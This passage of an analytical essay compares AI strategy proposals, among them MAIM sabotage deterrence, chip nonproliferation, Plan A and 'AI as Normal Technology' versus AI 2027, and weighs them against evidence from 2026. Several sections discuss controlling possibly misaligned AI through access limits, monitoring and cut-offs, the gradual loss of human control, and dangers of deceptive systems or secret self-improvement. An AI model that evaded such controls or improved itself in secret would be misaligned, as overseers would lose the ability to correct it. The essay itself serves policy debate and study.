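Damage beyond the AI project lowers the threshold from 83% to 50% in the example, which gives states a reason to threaten it. MIRI thinks they would have to threaten it to deter a determined rival. Such threats would carry a much greater danger of war. Developers can restore a sabotaged model from an earlier copy, and the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them.

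That danger also weakens the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues worry that states might attack too early, based on poor intelligence, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They argue that states will be tempted to attack anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives them steps short of war. This is a fair answer if the only alternative is an unregulated race. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later paper by Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

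#### The nuclear comparison

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough weapons survive to strike back, and retaliation almost certainly succeeds. Governments also rarely lose control of their warheads, and all sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks four of these features (the obvious line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and may lack the other three.

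Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the criteria don't apply because MAIM works by pre-emption. Rivals disable a project before it can harm them, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so they don't need a surviving arsenal or proof of who attacked whom. This answers the points about retaliation and attribution, but it makes visibility more important, because a state that pre-empts must act on a forecast rather than respond to an unmistakable attack. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

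### Nonproliferation and the role of computing power

Mutual threats might restrain governments, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect them to restrain terrorists. Superintelligence Strategy proposes three ways to keep dangerous AI from them. Governments would license and track advanced chips as they do enriched uranium, and chips could report their location or shut down if smuggled. Companies would guard model weights well enough to prevent theft by terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, though not by the best foreign spies, and an international agreement would ban publishing the weights of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would also screen customers, block dangerous requests, and share legal liability if someone used their systems to cause great harm.

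The emphasis on chips depends on the claim that computing power, or compute, is "the dominant factor driving AI performance". The paper supports this claim with a chart of models trained with roughly 10²² to 10²⁵ operations, which shows a 96.5% correlation between the logarithm of compute and a combined capabilities score.

Evidence from Anthropic complicates this. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that progress could accelerate without much larger training runs as AI took over more research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish also favoured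 lowering the threshold for regulation to 10²⁵ operations.

The correlation may be accurate without showing that compute was the main cause. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so part of the improvement in a chart of compute against performance comes from algorithms. The effects of the two are also hard to separate in principle. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, while a run 100,000 times larger becomes four times as efficient.

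Chip controls are therefore still useful. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a group with few chips may gain little from techniques that work best at scale. But the controls become less effective over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a task that took 100,000 chips would take about 1,200 four years later. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation only gives society time to become more resilient. Progress in algorithms shortens that time and could also make a state's project easier to hide, which would weaken MAIM.

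### Competitiveness and the erosion of control

The third part of the strategy is to remain strong as AI becomes more important. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the West's advanced AI chips and which China might invade. They want Western governments to subsidise chip factories at home, secure their supply of drones, and make immigration easier for AI scientists. They also want armies to use AI in command and in cyberattacks, with human approval for the most serious decisions.

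This advice to adopt AI quickly in order to compete is in tension with the paper's passage on the "erosion of control", because it would add to the pressure behind that process. The erosion is much like gradual disempowerment, and it ends when people have lost the skills to take charge again and can't switch the systems off without ruin.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose two main safeguards. AI forecasts would show leaders the likely consequences of their choices, and the law would give AI agents fiduciary duties, requiring them to be loyal to the people they serve and keep them informed. These safeguards would help a manager who might otherwise trust a deceptive system, but not the employees the manager replaces with AI, because the agent is loyal to the manager and an honest AI can be just as cheap as a dishonest one.

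Superintelligence Strategy also proposes compute shares, which come closer to addressing the concern in Gradual Disempowerment. Each citizen would hold a digital key to a portion of the country's compute, which only that citizen could use or rent out. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to cash payments alone, which a government could later withdraw. Citizens could withhold their compute much as workers can now withhold their labour. However, chips soon become obsolete, so someone would have to keep replacing them. The government would also have to respect the keys even when citizens used them against it.

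### Two later alternatives

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues published in March 2026, treats human influence and international security as a single problem. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a society in which people living alongside AI keep meaningful agency and enough stability among rival powers to build that society. The stability, in turn, depends on such a society. This suggests that MAIM would be incomplete even if it worked, because states could deter one another while their citizens lost influence at home.

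"AI 2040: Plan A", which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, starts with the United States and China agreeing to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* reported, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, described four principles in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments would buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, companies would publish nearly all their AI research, and AI would spread widely enough for other firms and countries to catch up. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built under it, so that a new race would not begin with far more compute.

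Plan A includes verification from the start, unlike the moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues reject. It estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare and monitor, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. A secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the open projects.

Anthropic's figures cast some doubt on that last point. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to exploit the published algorithms. Someone noted in reply that the company had described most of its models, but not all, so the strongest may have used more compute.

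Hendrycks and Khoja would probably say that governments won't sign such a deal without the threat of sabotage. Plan A itself puts the chance of anything like it happening at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live well on a "citizens' dividend". The plan relies on openness and competition among AI companies to prevent a concentration of power, since most citizens could no longer withhold their labour.

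## AI as Normal Technology: why its authors expect slow change and lasting control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society, whereas Plan A and *Superintelligence Strategy* take seriously the possibility that it will do so within a few years. They offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prediction describes what they see as the median outcome, and they don't attach probabilities to it. The prescription follows from their belief that technology doesn't determine its own effects, so people can still choose among very different futures.

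Electricity and the internet are "normal" technologies in this sense, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. Narayanan (2026) placed AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in his ICML keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* The effects of a normal technology can also be hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor point out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

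### What limits the speed of each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. The last two make up diffusion. In the example on their slides, the product is an AI code editor, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it. Adaptation would bring "extreme personalization", presumably software made for each user.

Methods can improve quickly, though researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But they intend their argument to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

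Products take longer because developers have to test them in the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Makers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but it took them over two decades because each round put people at risk. A travel-booking agent's mistakes are less dangerous but still cost enough to slow its learning. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry.

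Early adoption depends on how much people use a product, which is hard to judge from access alone. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Adaptation is slower still, because it may require new procedures, professional rules or laws. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

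Where errors are dangerous, safety concerns slow every stage. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques.

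Suppose developing an AI product takes 2 years and adapting to it takes 10. Developing it ten times faster cuts the total by 15%, from 12 years to 10.2. Even instant development would save only 2 years. The total would fall further if AI also sped up adaptation.

| Illustrative case | Development | Adaptation | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 2 years | 10 years | 12 years | – |
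| Development 10 times faster | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 | 15% |
| Adaptation also 2 times faster | 0.2 | 5 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Adaptation also 10 times faster | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 90% |
| Adaptation 10 times faster, except for 6 years that AI cannot shorten | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 45% |

The thesis therefore depends on how much of the adaptation process AI cannot shorten. AI could redesign a hospital's procedures and train its staff, but patients in a drug trial still need time to recover or fall ill. Adding the stages together is also too simple, because in practice they overlap and early users' experience informs further development.

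### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. A capable AI system likewise needs access to money, machines or authority before it can do much.

The feared loss of control would happen in two steps. Growing capabilities would give AI systems power, which they would then use against people's interests. Researchers who expect superintelligence are usually pessimistic about blocking the first step, so they work on alignment to block the second. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they think people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

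*AI as Normal Technology* argues that control doesn't require solving alignment. An operator who doesn't trust a system can restrict it to the files it needs, keep its actions reversible, monitor it for odd behaviour and install an automatic cut-off. The paper opposes having a person approve every action, because the approver would start to approve actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. It predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing it.

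"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will maintain oversight of AI mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among developers of self-driving cars, cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. By contrast, customers and regulators were slow to punish social media companies because the harms of social media are hard to trace to a particular product.

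The argument that profit will lead companies to supervise AI also weakens as AI improves, because a company has much less commercial reason to supervise a system that rarely fails than one that often does. The competitive pressure that worries Kulveit's group would be strongest with these more reliable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call full automation an "ever-present temptation" and want regulation to help resist it.

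### Resilience against nonproliferation

AI as Normal Technology also recommends putting the main defences against misuse outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, so email filters and browser warnings offer better protection than training the model to refuse. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen for suspicious orders whether or not AI helped the customer.

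Many of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others, such as openly publishing models and increasing competition, would be riskier because they would reduce the concentration of power but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing this second group cautiously and being ready to change course.

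"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, the controls on chips and model weights that Hendrycks and colleagues favour, partly because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread. As training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive controls to stop such models from spreading. Nonproliferation would also leave society dependent on a few models, creating single points of failure, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

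In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but favoured "extraordinary" government restrictions on dangerous AI. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Programs that search software for flaws have long outperformed unaided experts, and because anyone could use them, defenders made them a standard part of their work.

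*AI as Normal Technology* and *Superintelligence Strategy* differ less on nonproliferation in practice than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls a modest intervention and accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Because openly published models are only months behind, they think such measures would gain a few months at most, which governments should use to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. Hendrycks and colleagues also see nonproliferation as a way to gain time for resilience, but would accept much heavier restrictions. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes the danger of mass-casualty misuse seriously but argues that a strict regime would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

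Resilience has a political weakness, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local institutions to work together, and the US federal government is bad at this. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were still waiting for concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support. The argument that restrictions would add only a few months is not very reassuring if governments don't use the months they already have.

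### The dispute with the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and quickly reach superintelligence. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote Plan A, and the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the difference is that progress in *AI 2027* happens in relative isolation in a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on feedback from real use.

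Alexander answered *AI as Normal Technology* in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He and his colleagues expect recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems so capable that the limits described in the original essay no longer matter. They agree that the change would be gradual in the mathematical sense, but argue that it would still be dangerously fast.

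He also thinks the boldest adopters will set the pace of change, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the usual barriers hardly apply to them. Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, an inefficiency that could shrink.

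In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks that lie outside the AI system. Making a model more capable doesn't give it access to a hospital's private records or the authority to change the hospital's procedures. In the table's terms, faster AI research shortens development but leaves most of adaptation unchanged. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved".

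Alexander's point about learning is his best because it addresses one of the external limits. A car that could learn from a hundred trips instead of a million would need far less testing on public roads, though efficient learning would not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. His point about bold adopters is also partly right. A government could use AI to great effect long before most businesses had reorganised, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which is one of Alexander's three main cases.

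The two sides also differ on control. Alexander values it while AI is close to human ability, because it allows time to find better solutions. He doubts it would hold against a superintelligence, which he compares to a hostile intelligence service. An agency facing such an enemy has to secure its computers and also make sure its staff are loyal, and he sees alignment as the equivalent of ensuring that loyalty.

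#### What they agreed in November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his AI 2027 co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, but that strong AGI would not be one if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. They defined strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper.

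The *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat before that point. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI purely in a laboratory. They think their framework might remain useful if strong AGI arrived gradually, through experience in the world, but accept that their view would have failed or lost its usefulness if it came within a decade.

Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

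They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not run critical infrastructure on their own. The *AI 2027* authors had two reservations. They might later entrust important decisions to systems rigorously shown to be safe, and they expected control without alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Everyone thought it would be dangerous for AI to improve itself rapidly in secret, whether or not they expected it.

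Their expectations for the next few years overlap so much that evidence from 2026 can rarely show which is right, though evidence on particular tasks is more informative.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argue that chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that good human forecasters are already near that limit.

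The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, someone who always says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest average possible. Someone who says 60% will average 0.22, so perfect judgement would improve that score by only 0.01. However, better information might show that the chance was really 90%, which would lower the minimum to 0.09. An AI could therefore forecast better than people by finding evidence they had missed, even if it judged the same evidence no better.

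Alexander objects in the AI Futures Project piece that people have repeatedly surpassed the apparent limit of human forecasting. Someone writing in 1980 might have taken professional pundits as the limit, before the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" and the platform Metaculus found better ways to combine predictions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people with better tools are what they mean by human ability. This is consistent, but it makes their prediction hard to refute unless the tools stay simple, because a team allowed to consult the best AI could always copy its answers.

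Persuasion is harder to test ethically because the person being persuaded must have something to lose. In an evaluation that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to report whether they believed a claim, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, a few users seemed to have acted against their own values, but the study didn't compare Claude with human persuaders. None of this evidence settles either prediction. A fair test of forecasting would compare an AI working alone with a trained team on the same unresolved questions. Testing persuasion fairly would require higher stakes and skilled human rivals.

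### Capability in 2026

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

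This is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, on work much closer to a real job than the exams and coding puzzles Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. It makes it less likely that practical ability will lag far behind benchmarks for long. It is weak evidence about diffusion, because a customer still has to find out which results are among the 59% that fall short. But early effects may well show up in freelance work, since clients hire for one project at a time and have few procedures to change.

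Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the gap varies a good deal by task.

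In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had acknowledged in May that agents could work almost unaided for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks.

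### Diffusion in 2026

Thompson's economic evidence fits their prediction. According to the summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, by spring 2026 American growth was still average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures are evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but not against *AI 2027*, whose authors also expect fairly gradual diffusion before strong AGI. The figures also predate the models that scored so well in November.

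Figures on adoption depend heavily on what counts as use. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys of doctors evidently differed in their questions and respondents. None of these figures shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of AI or whether hospitals reorganised their work, which would be better evidence of diffusion.

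Self-driving cars are a clearer case of a product spreading widely, and by its maker's measure safely, while regulators continue to decide where people may use it. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week and that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred them from freeways that November after several entered a construction closure.

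### What would count against the thesis

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a technical breakthrough should not by itself make anyone more sceptical of their view, and that a disappointing model should not count in its favour. The core of their thesis is that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that deployment has many steps. They call this almost tautological, and hardly any evidence could refute it. Their claim that the steps will take decades is easier to refute and more interesting.

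The authors say that strong AGI within a decade would refute their thesis. One earlier sign against it would be rapid adoption in high-stakes work, which their original essay says had not yet occurred even where regulation was absent. If insurers or hospitals began to let AI make important decisions alone within a year or two of a new method appearing, that would cast serious doubt on the thesis. So would evidence that AI was greatly shortening the time adaptation takes, as in the fourth row of the table.

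Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has shifted slightly. Their 2025 guide applies the framework even to AI that improves its own capabilities. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor were then still writing their book, which they had planned to finish in late 2026.

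Others think the exception may soon apply. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects AI to automate AI research end to end. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards this but are less sure how much such automation would accelerate AI's capabilities. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and made measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement the first item on its agenda. They plan to repeat their test of AI research regularly with newer models.
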